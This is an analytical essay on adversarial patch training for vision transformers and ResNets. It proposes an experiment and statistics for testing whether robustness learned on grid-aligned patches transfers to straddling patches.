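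Suppose an aligned patch moves the 768 inputs of its cell by a total distance D from their clean values. If a patch straddling four cells makes changes of the same size, the squared distances in those cells add up to D², so each cell moves by about D/2. A network that had learned to discount only tokens more than 0.7D from normal, for example, would discount the aligned patch's token but none of the straddling patch's four tokens.

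By the same reasoning, straddling-only training should carry over to aligned patches, since a network that reacts to a deviation of D/2 would also react to one of D. But straddling-only training leaves three quarters of every attacked cell clean, so the network could instead learn to recover the cell's content from the clean pixels. An aligned patch leaves no clean pixels in the cell, so a network that depended on them would fail.

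Patch training may instead make the network base its decision on more of the image. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (2023) observes that attention tends to rely on a few important tokens. If patch training spread that reliance over many tokens, one corrupted token or four partly corrupted ones would not determine the prediction, and training on either alignment would protect against the other.

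Croce and Hein's results fit this second possibility better. Aligned patches raised the loss of the ordinary DeiT-small much more than misaligned ones did, but this gap disappeared after ℓ∞ training, which favours neither placement. Training on one kind of patch rewards a network for specialising in a way that ℓ∞ training doesn't, so the results show only that a transformer can lose its special weakness to aligned patches.

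A ResNet has no 16-pixel grid at its input, so neither placement should be special. Any straddling position is also only eight pixels from an aligned one on each axis, and Wu and colleagues' results suggest that protection extends across short distances. The ResNet's greater weakness at the centre should affect both sets of positions about equally.

These results suggest that a ResNet would transfer at least as well as a plain transformer between aligned and straddling patches, though this is an inference from separate experiments. A convolutional network can also specialise when trained on few positions, as the poor transfer from a fixed position to random ones shows.

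### An experiment that would decide

The test needs a vision transformer, a convolutional network and a hybrid of the two. DeiT-small and ResNet-50 can be the first two, as they are similar in size. The hybrid could be Singh and colleagues' small ViT with overlapping convolutions at its input, since it keeps the transformer blocks and mainly changes how pixels become tokens. Each architecture needs three patch-trained versions, one for each set of positions, and a fourth trained without patches as a control, for a total of twelve networks.

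All versions should start from a normally trained network and receive the same data augmentation, number of epochs and number of attack rounds per image. Patch positions should be drawn at random from the allowed set, not searched for, so that no version gets a stronger attack. Wu and colleagues needed only five epochs of patch training on their face recognition network, which suggests that fine-tuning might be feasible on ImageNet as well.

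Every network is then tested against aligned patches, straddling patches and patches at random positions. The attacker must optimise each patch from scratch at its test position, using a loss that depends only on the network's output, so that the same attack can be used for every placement and architecture.

Each test set should contain 169 positions. For the aligned set, this means dropping one outer row and one outer column of cells for every image. Choosing the sides at random would keep the set centred on average, so neither placement would benefit from being closer to the middle.

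The attack also has to be long, because short attacks greatly overstated the robustness of Rao and colleagues' networks. Croce and Hein's two-stage search would take about 19,700 rounds per image for each set of 169 positions. For 1,000 images and three test sets, attacking one network would take about as much computation as three to four epochs of patch training on ImageNet with 25 rounds per attacked image.

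The experiment should record the share of positions at which the attack succeeds, as well as accuracy under the search, because a search over positions can hide a difference between the placements.

### Measuring transfer, and how precisely

Let R(a, s) stand for the accuracy of a network trained on aligned patches and tested on straddling ones, and define R(a, a), R(s, a) and R(s, s) in the same way. The cost of having trained on the wrong placement is then

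cost on straddling patches = R(s, s) − R(a, s)

cost on aligned patches = R(a, a) − R(s, a)

Each line compares two networks on the same test, so a placement that is harder for every network doesn't affect the comparison. If one network is better overall, its advantage raises the difference on one line and lowers it on the other by the same amount, so it cancels when the two differences are added. The sum is zero if matching the training placement to the test placement has no effect.

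As a made-up example, suppose the network trained on aligned patches scores 45 percent on aligned patches and 30 percent on straddling ones, while the network trained on straddling patches scores 40 and 42 percent. Training on the other alignment then lowers the score by 12 points on straddling patches and 5 on aligned ones, 17 in total. If the control scores zero on both tests, aligned training gives 30/42, or 71 percent, of the protection that straddling training gives against straddling patches.

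The precision depends on how many images change outcome between the two tests. If b images fall only to straddling patches and c only to aligned ones, out of n images, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

On Croce and Hein's ℓ∞-trained DeiT-small, b was 33, c was 11 and n was 1,000, which gives a standard error of 0.66 percentage points and a 95 percent interval of about 1.3 points to either side. If each placement had been tested on a separate set of 1,000 images instead of the same set, the standard error would have been 1.9 points, almost three times as large.

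The sum of the two accuracy drops combines results from two networks. If 44 images change outcome in each network and these changes are independent, the sum has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The difference in this sum between DeiT-small and ResNet-50 has a standard error of 1.3 points, so only a difference of about 2.6 points or more would be clearly distinguishable from sampling noise. With 5,000 images, that threshold would fall to about 1.2 points.

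Poor transfer would make more images change outcome, which would increase the standard error somewhat. If 200 of 1,000 images changed outcome, the standard error for a single network would be at most 1.4 points, still small compared with a failure as large as the one Rao and colleagues observed.

These errors reflect only the choice of images. Two networks trained identically from different random starts can also differ, and testing more images doesn't reduce that variation. Estimating it would take at least three training runs per version, which would raise the number of networks from 12 to 36.

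### Reading the possible results

The results for DeiT-small and ResNet-50 would support different explanations:

| DeiT-small | ResNet-50 | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both costs near zero | Both costs near zero | Patch training makes both networks use wider evidence, and alignment in training matters little |
| High cost on straddling patches only | Both costs near zero | Aligned training teaches the transformer to discount single corrupted tokens |
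| High cost on aligned patches only | Both costs near zero | Straddling training teaches the transformer to rely on the clean part of each cell |
| Both costs high | Both costs near zero | The transformer specialises in whichever division of the patch it trained on |
| Both costs high | Both costs equally high | Networks specialise in exact positions, and the token grid is not the main cause |

If training DeiT-small on one patch alignment carries over poorly to the other, the hybrid helps locate the cause. The hybrid has the same kind of attention but overlapping filters at its input, so if its training carries over well, that would point to DeiT-small's separate token cells. If training carries over about as poorly in both models, that would suggest the cause lies in the transformer blocks or in the training.

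The uniformly trained networks would show whether a defender has to take the grid into account. If uniform training on DeiT-small worked as well as aligned training against aligned patches, and as well as straddling training against straddling patches, random placement would be enough. If it fell short only against exactly aligned patches, the defender should sample those positions during training more often than their 0.45 percent share under uniform placement.

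Even if a transformer's protection carries over poorly to a placement it hadn't trained on, it could still beat the ResNet there. In the example above, DeiT-small's 30 percent on unseen straddling patches would be better than the score of a ResNet-50 that got 25 percent on both placements. Accuracy on unseen placements therefore shows which network is safer to use better than how well its protection carries over.
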